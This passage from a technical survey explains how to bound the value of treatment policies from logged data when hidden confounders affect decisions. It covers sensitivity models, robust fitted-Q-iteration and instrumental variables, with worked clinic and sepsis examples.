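Kausik and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a policy's value, even with unlimited data and a memoryless confounder. They construct two models that produce the same records. At each step, the state is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A hidden condition is either favourable or unfavourable, and action 1 leads to a good state exactly when the condition is favourable. With one choice of their numbers, the models are as follows.

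| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| How often the condition is favourable | 60% | 40% |
| How often the decision-maker takes action 1 when it is favourable | 40% | 60% |
| How often the decision-maker takes action 1 when it is unfavourable | 60% | 40% |
| Share of records with action 1 | 48% | 48% |
| Good states after action 1 in the records | 50% | 50% |
| Good states if someone always imposes action 1 | 60% | 40% |

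We can choose the effects of the other action so that its records match too. Over 100 steps, always taking action 1 is worth 60 in the first model and 40 in the second. The gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, and more extreme percentages bring it close to the full possible range. But in those extreme versions, the decision-maker hardly ever takes action 1. This agrees with the natural bounds, which are also nearly uninformative about rarely taken actions.

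Kausik and colleagues show that *fitted Q-evaluation* can fail badly when the hidden variable has memory. This standard method works backwards and averages over all records with the same state and action. In their example, taking action 1 in the good state earns 1. If the person has taken action 1 at every step so far, taking it again guarantees another good state. Once they have taken the other action, each later state is good with probability one over the number of steps. The hidden variable records whether the person has always taken action 1. The behaviour policy does not depend on it and chooses each action with equal probability at every step.

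Always taking action 1 for 100 steps is worth 100, but the recursion gives an estimate of about 7.8. After ten steps, only about one record in a thousand still has an unbroken streak, so most people in the good state are there by luck. Because the method averages over them, it gives action 1 a low estimated chance of leading to another good state.

This result is weaker than it may appear because it concerns a family of methods, not what the records can determine. The behaviour policy is random and the hidden variable is a function of the recorded actions, so an analyst who used the full history as the state, or reweighted whole trajectories, would get the right answer with unlimited data. In practice this is difficult, because only about one record in 10³⁰ follows the policy for all 100 steps. Bruns-Smith similarly notes that, even in a randomised trial, a lasting hidden variable biases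 many standard methods, though not reweighting methods.

A hidden variable that never changes can be easier to deal with than one that changes slowly. Kausik and colleagues call the unchanging kind a *global confounder*. If each person's record is long, it contains many traces of the same hidden value, which an algorithm can use to sort the records into groups. The hidden variable is constant within each group, so it can no longer confound the results there. One then evaluates the policy in each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with the patients' diabetes status hidden, this approach clearly outperformed methods that ignored the confounder.

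The guarantee holds only if the groups' states evolve differently after some action that both groups take often enough, and if the records are long enough to show the difference. It also requires that people in each group received the actions the target policy calls for. The clinic with lasting responders fails this condition. Its patients are easy to sort, since the doctor treats some at every visit and never treats the rest, but the records don't show what the drug would do for the untreated group.

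Kausik and colleagues also prove that the records must be long. They construct groups that differ only in a remote part of the state space, which short records never reach. Even with infinitely many short records, it is impossible to tell the groups apart or determine what a policy would achieve for someone who starts in the remote part. This is partly a coverage problem, though, because nobody in the data is ever in that part.

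### A lasting variable with a known form

*Sharp bounds for population and principal effects under latent sequential ignorability* (Ohnishi, 2026) covers two treatments with a yes-or-no response between them. The hidden variable lasts, but it is specifically each person's *response profile*, which states whether they would respond with the first treatment and whether they would respond without it. The records show only one of these two answers for each person.

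*Latent sequential ignorability* has two conditions. The first treatment must be independent of the profile and the potential outcomes, given the baseline characteristics. The second treatment may depend on the profile, but it must be independent of the potential outcomes among people with the same characteristics, first treatment and profile. Unlike a memoryless confounder at the first step, the profile can therefore affect both the second treatment and the final outcome.

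In one of Ohnishi's examples, 50% of people would respond with the first treatment and 10% without it. After the first treatment, half of the responders and half of the non-responders go on to the second, and half of those who receive it in each group have a good outcome. We want to know what share of people would have a good outcome if everyone received both treatments. If the yes-or-no confounder is unrestricted, that share could be anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

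If a person's two potential responses are independent, 10% of the people in each recorded group would have responded without the first treatment. The rate of good outcomes under universal treatment is highest if all of this 10% received the second treatment and did badly. They would then make up 20% of those who received it, so the other 80% must have had good outcomes at a rate of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 to give the recorded rate of one half. If everyone received both treatments, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.625 = 9/16. If the 10% all did well instead, the same calculation gives 7/16.

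The interval from 7/16 to 9/16 is a quarter as wide as the unrestricted one. If the analyst doesn't know how the two potential responses are related, the interval widens and runs from 5/12 to 7/12. The bounds are narrow because the first treatment reveals how common each response is, and in this example the uncommon profiles are too rare to shift the average far.

The method is less conclusive in Ohnishi's real application, which uses data on 1,932 gym members from a trial of an incentive programme. The question is whether going to the gym in week 2 makes people more likely to go in week 5. If a person's average outcome is assumed not to depend on the unseen half of the profile, the effect is an increase of 18.6 percentage points. Without that assumption, but assuming that the effects for different profiles differ by at most 10 points, the estimated bounds are −19.0 and 42.9. Even if the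 effects are assumed to be equal, the bounds are −17.2 and 37.5, so the sign of the effect remains unknown.

Motivation or a work schedule could also break the assumption if it varies among members with the same profile and affects attendance in both weeks. Randomising the incentive doesn't prevent this, because members choose whether to go in week 2. The method also covers only two treatments. Ohnishi describes longer histories as an open problem, since a single profile would have to be compatible with several treatment decisions.

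### Can the records show that a hidden variable lasts?

Logged data can sometimes show that a confounder is not memoryless. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that if the confounder is memoryless, the logged data are Markov, meaning that given the current state, the action and the next state are independent of everything earlier. An analyst can check, for example, whether last month's treatment predicts this month's among patients in the same recorded state. In the clinic with lasting responders, last month's treatment predicts this month's perfectly, so if the state contains only the patient's current condition, the records rule out a memoryless confounder.

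A failed check may only mean that the state leaves out relevant recorded history, such as earlier treatments that the doctor consulted. The natural response is to add that history, but each addition weakens the test. Once the state contains the full history, no earlier history remains to check, so any records pass. The state contained the full history when backward induction gave exactly 0.6 for a true rate of 0.3.

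Records can also be consistent with a simpler hidden state when that assumption is badly wrong. In the five-step problem, suppose five independent coin tosses at the start fix a hidden treatment plan for each person. Everyone in the records follows their plan, and the outcomes have the recorded frequencies, but anyone forced off their plan by an intervention would get an outcome of 0. Because the tosses are independent, the logged data look exactly as they would with a memoryless confounder, and the memoryless bounds for always treating are 0.30 and 0.80. But only one person in 32 has a plan to be treated at every step, so the true value is 0.6 / 32, or about 0.02.

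No doctor's records would arise this way, but the example shows that passing the check does not prove the assumption. To justify the assumption, an analyst has to know what the decision-makers saw but did not record. An analyst who suspects that they noticed frailty can ask that future records include a measure of it, or use the much wider interval from matching trajectories.

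## How much does a limit on the strength of confounding narrow the bounds?

The natural bounds allow for doctors who sort their patients perfectly, as in the responder model, but few real doctors could do that. A *sensitivity model* therefore limits how far a hidden variable may shift the odds of an action. The limit is a number called the *sensitivity parameter*, and an analyst can compute bounds for a range of its values, starting with the one that means no hidden confounding.

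### Two ways to set the limit

The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. A doctor who treats two patients in three treats at odds of 2. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares the odds for a patient whose hidden variable has the value u with the odds for all patients in the same recorded state:

1/Λ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Λ

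Suppose the doctor treats half of the patients in some state. With Λ = 2, a patient's chance of treatment must stay between one third and two thirds, whatever their hidden traits. If the doctor treats only 10% of them, the chance must stay between about 5% and 18%.

An older model by Paul Rosenbaum compares two patients with the same recorded state but different hidden values, and assumes that their odds of treatment differ by at most a factor of Γ. Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, use both models and call them related but slightly different. The same number is a stricter assumption as a Γ than as a Λ. The overall chance of treatment is an average over hidden values, so its odds lie between the lowest and highest odds. A Γ of 4 therefore guarantees that Λ is at most 4, while a Λ of 2 allows two patients' odds to differ by a factor of up to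 2 × 2 = 4.

Both models rule out the responder model at any finite value, because its doctor always treats responders. Neither limits how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome.

### The bound for one decision

As with the natural bounds, the unknown quantity is the average outcome that people who did not receive treatment a would have had under it. By Bayes' rule, the limit on the odds of treatment implies that if these people had received a, each outcome would have been between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among them as it is in the records of people who did receive it.

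To make the unseen average as low as possible, we multiply the frequency of the worst recorded outcomes by Λ and that of all the others by 1/Λ. The new frequencies must still add up to 1. If p is the share of recorded outcomes that we multiply by Λ, then pΛ + (1 − p)/Λ = 1, which gives p = 1/(1 + Λ). Every outcome keeps at least 1/Λ of its recorded frequency, and all of the remaining weight goes to the worst share:

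lowest unseen average = E[Y | a] / Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) share of outcomes under a)

The highest unseen average uses the best share instead. Finance has a name for such a tail mean, *conditional value at risk*.

In the clinic, the doctor treated half of the patients, and 60% of those treated recovered. The unseen average is the recovery rate the untreated patients would have had on the drug. With Λ = 2, its lowest value is 0.6/2 = 0.3, because none of the worst third of the treated patients recovered and their mean is 0. Its highest value is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, because all of the best third recovered. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be between 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

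A simple model attains the lower limit. Half of all patients have a hidden trait, and the doctor treats two thirds of those who have it and one third of those who don't. On the drug, 90% of patients with the trait recover and none of those without it do. Two thirds of the treated patients have the trait, so 60% of treated patients recover, as in the records. If everyone were treated, 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% would recover.

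The table repeats the calculation for other values of Λ.

| Λ | Recovery if everyone took the drug | Recovery if nobody took it | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 | −0.175 to 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.70 | −0.34 to 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

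At Λ = 1, the bounds reduce to a single value, the same one as under sequential ignorability. As Λ grows, they approach the natural bounds. The bounds on the effect are also sharp, because a single hidden trait can produce the worst case for one action and the best case for the other. Shen and colleagues point out that under Rosenbaum's model, combining separate bounds for the two actions generally does not give a tight bound on the effect.

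How much a given Λ helps follows from the formula. Subtracting the lowest unseen average from the highest shows that the width of the interval is

P(not a) × (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean of the best share − mean of the worst share)

The last factor cannot exceed the full range of the outcome, so the interval is at most 1 − 1/Λ times as wide as the natural bounds. That is at most half as wide with Λ = 2, but it can be 80% as wide with Λ = 5. Outcomes that vary by degrees give narrower intervals than yes-or-no outcomes. For example, if recorded outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst third averages 1/6 and the best third 5/6, so with Λ = 2 the interval is a third as wide as the natural bounds.

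The model only reweights the outcomes recorded among people who received the action, so it implicitly assumes that the action would have caused no other outcomes in people who didn't receive it. If no treated patient died, the model implies that the drug would have killed none of the untreated patients, however large Λ is. The bounds for a very large Λ then stay narrower than the natural bounds. A doctor who withheld a drug from exactly the patients it would have killed would violate the model at every finite Λ. If nobody in a state received the action, there are no recorded outcomes to reweight, so the model gives no bound.

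### A Bellman equation with a limit on confounding

If the confounder is memoryless, the one-step bound can replace the natural bounds inside the Bellman equation. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, do this with Tan's model. Let T be the reward plus the (discounted) lower limit for the next state. Then

Q⁻(s, a) = α E[T | s, a] + (1 − α) × (mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) share of T in state s under a)

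where α = P(a | s) + P(not a | s)/Λ. This is the bound for one decision with the recorded part and the unseen part added together. In the clinic with Λ = 2, α is 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45, as before.

For the recurring illness, always treating is now worth between 4.5 and 7, compared with 3 to 8 under the natural bounds. The chance of completing the three-visit course is between 0.45³ = 0.09 and 0.70³ = 0.34, compared with 0.03 to 0.51 under the natural bounds. In the HIV example with confounding only at the first visit, Λ = 2 narrows the bounds on the final CD4 count under treatment at both visits from 140.1–156.4 to 145.1–153.2.

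A small limit on the strength of confounding can show which of two policies is better even when every decision is confounded, which the natural bounds can never do. With Λ = 1.2, always treating the recurring illness is worth at least 5.6, and never treating it is worth at most 5.42.

#### More than two actions

The equation is sharp for two actions. Dividing the odds of one action by Λ multiplies the odds of the other by Λ, so one hidden trait can be the worst case for both. With three or more actions, there may be no hidden trait that is the worst case for all of them. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give an example in which the decision-maker takes three actions with frequencies 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and Λ is 3. In each action's separate worst case, its probability given the hidden value is 1/16 or 3/8 for the first action, 1/7 or 3/5 for the second, and 1/4 or 3/4 for the third. No choice of one number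 from each pair adds up to 1, so no decision-maker could produce all three worst cases at once.

The bounds remain valid, but they can be too wide for a policy that randomises between actions, or for a comparison of two actions in the same state. This problem does not arise for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because its value depends on only one worst case per state.

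#### Fitting the equation by regression

With many or continuous states, one cannot solve the equation state by state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou estimate it with a modified version of fitted-Q-iteration, which works backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action in each state, and compute α.
2. For every record, compute T from the reward and the Q-function already fitted for the next step.
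3. Estimate the cut-off Z(s, a) below which the worst 1/(1 + Λ) share of T falls.
4. Replace T with αT + (1 − α)[Z − (1 + Λ) max(Z − T, 0)], and regress this on the state and action.

When Z is correct, the average of the expression in the last step equals the right-hand side of the equation. The average is also at its maximum there and nearly flat around it, so a small error in Z barely changes it. In a simulation with 25 state variables, 5,000 observations and four steps, the mean squared error of the estimated value at Λ = 2 was 0.41, against 0.69 for a version without this property. At Λ = 15, the error was 2.7 with the property and 433 without it.

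These figures measure how well the method estimates its worst case, and a second simulation tested how well the resulting policies perform. A patient's health changes over five steps, and a hidden condition determines whether an aggressive treatment helps or harms. The behaviour policy depends on this condition and often uses the treatment when it helps, so the treatment looks better in the records than it is. Ordinary fitted-Q-iteration learned policies with an average value of −2.34. The robust version reached −2.01 with Λ = 2 and −1.82 with Λ = 4, and adding the previous state to the current one raised the value at Λ = 4 to −1.57.

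The hidden condition in this simulation tends to last from one step to the next, which violates the memoryless assumption, so improvement was not guaranteed. But always giving the moderate treatment would have had a value of 0. The robust method recovered at most about a third of the loss, even with Λ well above the true value of 2.04.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou also study how the gap between the ordinary value and the worst-case value grows with time. They use a simple model where the next state is a multiple of the current one plus normally distributed noise. In this model, the gap is at most proportional to the logarithm of Λ. The upper limit on the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances die out, but it can grow exponentially if they build up. A longer horizon may therefore widen the gap more than a larger Λ does in this model.

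### Long-run averages

In problems with no natural end, what matters is the long-run average reward per step. Kallus and Zhou bound this average under Tan's model (they write the parameter as Γ). They work with a ratio w(s) rather than Q-values. This ratio is the share of time the target policy would spend in state s, divided by the share the behaviour policy spent there. The records show the behaviour policy's shares, so if w were known, the target policy's average reward would be the average over the records of w(s) times the reward.

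Suppose a clinic's patients are either ill or well each month. Well patients relapse with probability 0.3, whatever the doctor does. Ill patients get the drug half of the time, with the same recovery figures as before, so 55% of them recover and patients are well 0.55/(0.55 + 0.3) = 65% of the time. If ill patients always got the drug, their recovery rate would be between 0.45 and 0.70 with Λ = 2. They would then be well between 60% and 70% of the time, and w for the well state would be between 0.93 and 1.08.

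With two states, one can do this by hand. In general, w must make the flow into each state under the target policy equal the time spent there. This balance condition multiplies w by the inverse of the behaviour policy's true action probabilities, which depend on the hidden variable. Kallus and Zhou replace these inverse probabilities with one unknown weight for each combination of state, action and next state, and use Tan's model to limit each weight.

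For any proposed w, a linear program can check whether suitable weights exist. Finding the w with the lowest or highest value is much harder because w and the weights are both unknown and multiply each other. The exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou suggest a general-purpose solver for small problems and an approximate gradient search for larger ones. The gradient search may return too narrow an interval, like the searches Balke and Pearl warned about.

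The tests are small. In a random walk between two states with rewards 1 and 2, the behaviour policy takes an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on a hidden variable, which corresponds to a parameter of 3. With the parameter set to 3, the bounds contained the true value of 1.5 in every version of the walk tested. On a windy grid of nine squares, the estimated bounds converged as the records grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, but larger parameters tended to produce more error in small samples.

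### One confounded decision or all of them

When a hidden variable can persist across decisions, the bias from even a small Γ at each decision can add up. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which actions have no effect. A fair coin U determines the outcome, 1 or 0, so every policy has a value of 0.5. At each step, the odds that the decision-maker chooses action 1 are Γ times as high if U = 1 as if U = 0. People with U = 1 are therefore overrepresented among those who received action 1 every time. With Γ = 2, ordinary methods would estimate the value of always choosing action 1 as 0.59 after one decision, 0.85 after five and 0.97 after ten.

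Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on problems where confounding affects only one decision, at a known step. Their example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients in emergency departments often have no earlier medical record, and an undiagnosed heart condition can delay antibiotics. After the first decision about antibiotics, the team may follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

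The bound for the confounded step comes from a regression. The lowest possible unseen average is the prediction that minimises the squared errors, with errors counted Γ times as heavily when the outcome is below the prediction. In the clinic with Γ = 2, this prediction κ satisfies 0.6(1 − κ) = 2 × 0.4κ, so κ = 3/7. Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of at least 0.30 + 0.5 × 3/7 ≈ 0.51. When the confounded step is part of a longer sequence, the method also reweights the records to account for the target policy's choices at the other steps.

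A cruder method divides every positive outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. In the clinic this gives a lower bound of 0.6/2 = 0.30, the same as with no limit on confounding. The bound is this loose because the method lets all the weights shrink together, although they must average 1.

Namkoong and colleagues used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and up to five steps to compare policies that give or withhold antibiotics at the start and then act the same way. They generated records with a true Γ of 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the cruder bounds showed this only up to 1.75.

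Another simulation modelled speech treatment for minimally verbal autistic children. One policy starts with language therapy and adds a speech device after 12 weeks for children who respond slowly, and the other uses the device throughout. In records without hidden confounding, the bounds ranked the first policy higher up to a Γ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the cruder method. In another version, the first policy was worse, but ordinary estimates ranked it higher when the true Γ was 2. The bounds for Γ = 2 did not support that ranking.

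Namkoong and colleagues built both simulations so that exactly one decision was confounded, as their method assumes. The method worked in these simulations, but a real hospital would have to justify that assumption. With even two confounded decisions, the optimisation involves products of unknown ratios, which the method can't handle. They also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps because too few records matched the target policy.

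### Limits at every step without the memoryless assumption

Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, extends the marginal sensitivity model to several periods, each with its own limit. With two periods and a policy that treats both times, there are two comparisons:

- Among people treated in the first period, the outcome they would have under the full course may differ in frequency by a factor of at most Λ₁ between those who were treated in the second period and those who were not.
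- The same outcome may differ by a factor of at most Λ₀ between people who were and were not treated in the first period.

Both comparisons are between people with the same recorded history up to the decision. Since they concern the final outcome directly, the hidden variable can persist over time. The two ratios must also be consistent with each other. Tan proves that any pair of ratios with the required averages of 1 corresponds to some model with the same records, so one can search over ratios instead of complete models. Other versions of the model also restrict how the intermediate states may differ.

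We can apply this to the problem from the previous section, where the recorded action matches the policy half of the time at each step and 60% of the matching records have a good outcome. Suppose the intermediate states carry no information about the outcome, and Λ = 2 at every step. For the last step alone, the rate of good outcomes lies between 0.45 and 0.70. Each earlier step adds another unseen group, which multiplies the lower bound by 0.75 and moves the upper bound a quarter of the way towards 1.

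| Number of steps | No limit, confounder may last | Λ = 2, confounder may last | Λ = 2, memoryless confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.90 | 0.34 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.02 to 0.99 | 0.14 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.70 |

Over two steps, the limit narrows the bounds considerably. Over ten, it has almost no effect unless the confounder is memoryless. So for long sequences, an analyst can gain more from knowing whether the confounder persists from one step to the next than from halving the distance between Λ and 1.

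### Small changes to the chance of treatment

A hospital may only want to know what would happen if its doctors used a drug somewhat more often. Shen and colleagues study policies that multiply everyone's odds of treatment by a number δ. In the clinic, δ = 2 raises the chance of treatment from one half to two thirds. A patient whom doctors would never treat stays untreated, so the method doesn't need records of every action in every state.

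Shen and colleagues show that the interval for a modest change in policy can be narrower or wider than the interval for treating everyone, because the new policy's value depends on the unseen outcomes both with and without the treatment. In the clinic with Λ = 2, the interval for δ = 2 runs from 0.425 to 0.675, exactly as wide as the interval for treating everyone.

Even at δ = 1, which leaves the recorded chance of treatment unchanged, the bounds still span an interval from about 0.41 to 0.66, because the new policy assigns treatment at random and no longer uses what the doctor knew. The bounds therefore don't apply when a hospital asks its doctors to prescribe a little more using their own judgement.

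For a single decision, Shen and colleagues use Rosenbaum's model and provide an estimator. They apply it to a national survey of American adolescents to study whether being a victim of violence makes later offending more likely. The effect persists for any Γ below 3, or below 2.1 when they allow for sampling error at the 95% level. At Γ = 3, the bounds allow an offending risk of 5.54% whatever the change in the odds of victimisation. For treatments over several periods, they characterise sharp bounds under Tan's model but have no practical way to estimate them yet.

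### Where could a value of Λ come from?

The logged data do not determine Λ. The coin-toss model, which has Λ = 1, and the responder model, which exceeds every finite Λ, produce the same records. Models with a hidden trait like the one above can produce those records with any value in between. A bound computed with Λ = 2 is therefore only as credible as the analyst's reason for choosing 2.

A common way to justify a value of Λ is to compare unrecorded variables with recorded ones, using a procedure that Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe. The analyst removes one recorded variable, such as blood pressure, re-estimates the probability of each action and measures how much the odds change. After repeating this for every variable, the analyst can set Λ to the largest change or to a high quantile of the changes. If smoking status is the strongest recorded influence on treatment and changes the odds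 by a factor of 3, a doctor who believes that nothing unrecorded matters more than smoking can defend Λ = 3.

The value of Λ depends on which summary of the changes one picks. In the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis that Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse, the 90% quantile of the changes is 1.42 and the 99% quantile is 2.48. By the formula for the width, setting Λ to 1.42 allows an interval up to 30% as wide as the natural bounds for one decision, and setting it to 2.48 allows up to 60%. As they raised Λ, the recommended treatments shifted from intravenous fluids towards vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They note that this shift agrees with some clinical studies, but nobody knows the true value of the policies, so the agreement is weak evidence for any particular Λ.

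Comparison with recorded variables can also mislead. If two blood tests carry nearly the same information, removing either one hardly changes the odds, even if doctors rely heavily on what the tests measure. The problem gets worse when the state includes earlier measurements, since these often stand in for the removed variable. Bruns-Smith and Zhou warn that longer histories make the comparison harder to interpret. A more basic problem is that the most important thing a doctor notices, such as how ill a patient looks, may not be recorded at all.

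An analyst can also avoid choosing Λ in advance by reporting the value at which a conclusion reverses, which Namkoong and colleagues call the *design sensitivity*. In the clinic, the claim that the drug helps on average fails at Λ = 1.25. A hidden trait that moved the chance of treatment from 50% to 56% for some patients and to 44% for others could explain the whole apparent benefit. Most doctors would probably consider that much influence quite possible, so the claim is fragile.

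A Γ of 5.6 may correspond to a Λ anywhere from about 2.4 to 5.6, so reversal values from the two models can't be compared without converting them. A high reversal value also doesn't show that the actual confounding is weaker than that value. In the clinic from the first section, doctors treat everyone below a certain age, but patients' ages aren't recorded. The hidden variable therefore determines treatment completely, and no finite Λ or Γ is large enough to describe the confounding. The same is true of any strict rule based on unrecorded information, even if it applies to only a few patients.

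The limit Λ can also overstate confounding. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug mainly on days when a certain nurse is working, and the nurse has no effect on recovery. The odds of treatment then vary greatly with an unrecorded variable, but there is no confounding. Because Λ restricts only the choice of action, the bounds are as wide as they would be if the nurse's schedule could separate the patients who would recover from those who would not.

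Despite these problems, people can argue more usefully about Λ than about sequential ignorability as a whole. Bruns-Smith and Zhou argue that people can judge a limit on how decision-makers chose their actions more credibly than a limit directly on transition probabilities. For example, a doctor can say whether two patients with identical charts might have had a 30% and a 70% chance of getting the drug. Those figures correspond to a Γ of about 5.4 and, if the average chance was 50%, a Λ of about 2.3.

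## What other data or assumptions narrow the bounds?

A limit such as Λ restricts how strongly a decision-maker relied on unrecorded information. An analyst may instead know, for example, that a drug is harmless or that a lottery influenced who got it. Such knowledge narrows the interval for a single action, and the narrower interval can often replace the natural bounds in a calculation over many steps.

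### Knowing which way an effect or a bias runs

Suppose the drug in the clinic example harms nobody. Every untreated patient who recovered would then also have recovered on the drug, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of at least 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, up from the natural lower bound of 0.30. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, call the assumption that more treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse *monotone treatment response*.

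*Monotone treatment selection* is the assumption that the patients who received the drug would, on average, have done at least as well as the others if both groups had taken it or if neither had. This might hold because the doctor avoided giving the drug to frail people. Under this assumption, the untreated patients would have recovered at a rate of at most 0.6 with the drug, and the treated patients at a rate of at least 0.5 without it.

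| Assumption | Recovery if everyone took the drug | Recovery if nobody took it | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.55 |
| The drug harms nobody | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| Treated patients had better prospects | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.10 |
| Harmless drug and better prospects | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.10 |
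| Treated patients had worse prospects | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.55 |

The recorded difference of 0.10 is an upper limit on the drug's effect if the doctor tended to give it to patients with better prospects, and a lower limit if the doctor tended to give it to those with worse prospects. In the second case the drug must help on average, which the natural bounds could never establish. A doctor may know which kind of patient tended to get the drug even without being able to estimate Λ.

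In the recurring illness example with a memoryless confounder, if we assume the drug harms nobody, the value of always treating is between 5.5 and 8, and the value of never treating is between 2.5 and 5.5. Always treating is therefore at least as good as never treating, even though every decision is confounded.

Monotone response and monotone selection together bound the average outcome even when the outcome's range is unknown, because each unobserved average then lies between two observed ones. They also imply that the average observed outcome is at least as good among the treated as among the untreated. In the second section's tutoring example, the tutored pupils scored lower, so assuming both conditions would produce a lower bound above the upper bound.

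A *monotone instrument* is a recorded variable for which the average outcome under any given treatment never falls as the variable rises. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are fit, and fit patients would do at least as well on average as unfit ones under either treatment. Among unfit patients, 70% take the drug and 40% take it and recover. Among fit patients, 30% take it and 20% take it and recover. The natural bounds on the recovery rate if everyone took the drug are then 0.40 to 0.70 for unfit patients and 0.20 to 0.90 for fit ones. Since we assume fit patients do at least as well on average, their lower bound rises to 0.40, and the interval for the whole clinic narrows from 0.30–0.80 to 0.40–0.80.

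The gain depends on the doctor having treated unfit patients more often. Manski and Pepper show that a monotone instrument does not narrow the bounds when both natural limits already rise with it. They also warn against confusing a comparison of groups with a causal claim, because fit patients may recover more often even if making a patient fitter would not help.

### Instruments at every step

An ordinary instrument requires the average outcome under a given treatment to be the same in every group. Suppose the clinic sends a letter recommending the drug to a random half of its patients. With the letter, 80% take the drug, and 46% take it and recover. Without the letter, the figures are 20% and 14%. The natural bounds on the recovery rate if everyone took the drug are 0.46 to 0.66 in the group with letters and 0.14 to 0.94 in the group without them. If the letter affects recovery only through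 the drug, this rate lies in the overlap, between 0.46 and 0.66.

Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable*, use a new instrument at each stage. They study which mothers who give birth twice should deliver at hospitals with high-level neonatal intensive care. The instrument is the difference between the travel times to the nearest high-level and low-level units, which changes when a mother moves between births.

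They modify the Bellman recursion as follows:

1. At the last stage, use that stage's instrument to find the lowest and highest Q-value for each history and action.
2. Choose a point in each interval to serve as the value of that history. The lower end gives a worst-case analysis.
3. One stage earlier, add this value to the immediate reward, treat the sum as the outcome, and bound its average with the earlier instrument.

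In a two-visit example, a patient completes the course only by responding to the drug both times. The clinic sends letters at random before each visit, and the records of the second visit look the same whatever happened at the first. A patient who responded at the first visit will respond at the second with a probability between 0.46 and 0.66. Among patients who got the first letter, 46% took the drug and responded, and 20% did not take it. The recursion allows any final outcome for these 20%, so the completion rate under universal treatment is at least 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21 and at most 0.46 × 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.50. Without the letters, the limits would be 0.09 and 0.74 if the hidden variable may persist between visits.

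The limits of 0.21 and 0.50 also hold if the hidden variable persists between visits, provided that the history at the second visit includes the first letter. The recursion assumes nothing about the future of patients who did not take the drug, so those patients can differ from the others in any way. If the confounder were memoryless, their later prospects would be the same as everyone else's, and the upper limit would fall to 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44.

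Chen and Zhang consider it essential that the instrument vary over time, like daily rainfall, rather than stay fixed, like a genetic trait. A fixed instrument has already influenced the first action. For example, if the instrument is encouragement to take a drug, patients who took the drug at the first visit without encouragement probably had stronger hidden reasons for taking it than those who were encouraged. Among patients who took the drug at that visit, encouragement is therefore no longer independent of the hidden variable.

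An instrument can also give bounds that exclude the naive estimate, as in Balke and Pearl's antacid example, where even the sign of that estimate was wrong. A sensitivity model's interval contains the naive estimate for every value of Λ, because the model always allows for the absence of hidden confounding, as Chen and Zhang point out.

### Ruling out treatment regimes

*Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (Han, 2019) uses instruments to rank regimes by directly bounding the difference in value between every pair. Comparing separate intervals for each regime can miss a ranking that follows from the data. With two yes-or-no treatments and a yes-or-no outcome between them, there are eight regimes and 28 pairs. Each person has one response type that covers both periods, so hidden traits can persist from one period to the next. For each pair, two linear programs like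 those of Balke and Pearl give the lowest and highest difference.

A regime cannot be the best if another regime is better in every model that fits the records. The regimes not ruled out this way form the identified set of best regimes. Some pairs of regimes may remain unranked, so Han calls the ranking a *partial ordering*.

Further assumptions set the shares of some response types to zero. One of Han's assumptions excludes defiers among people with the same history. Heckman and Vytlacil (2000) showed in *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* that an equivalent assumption simplifies Manski's instrument bounds on the average effect of a single decision but does not narrow them. Under a stronger assumption, a treatment cannot help some people and harm others with the same history. Han does not specify in advance whether it helps or harms,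 since the data can reveal this. In a simulation under the stronger assumption, two of the eight regimes remained candidates when both periods had an instrument, and three remained when only the first did.

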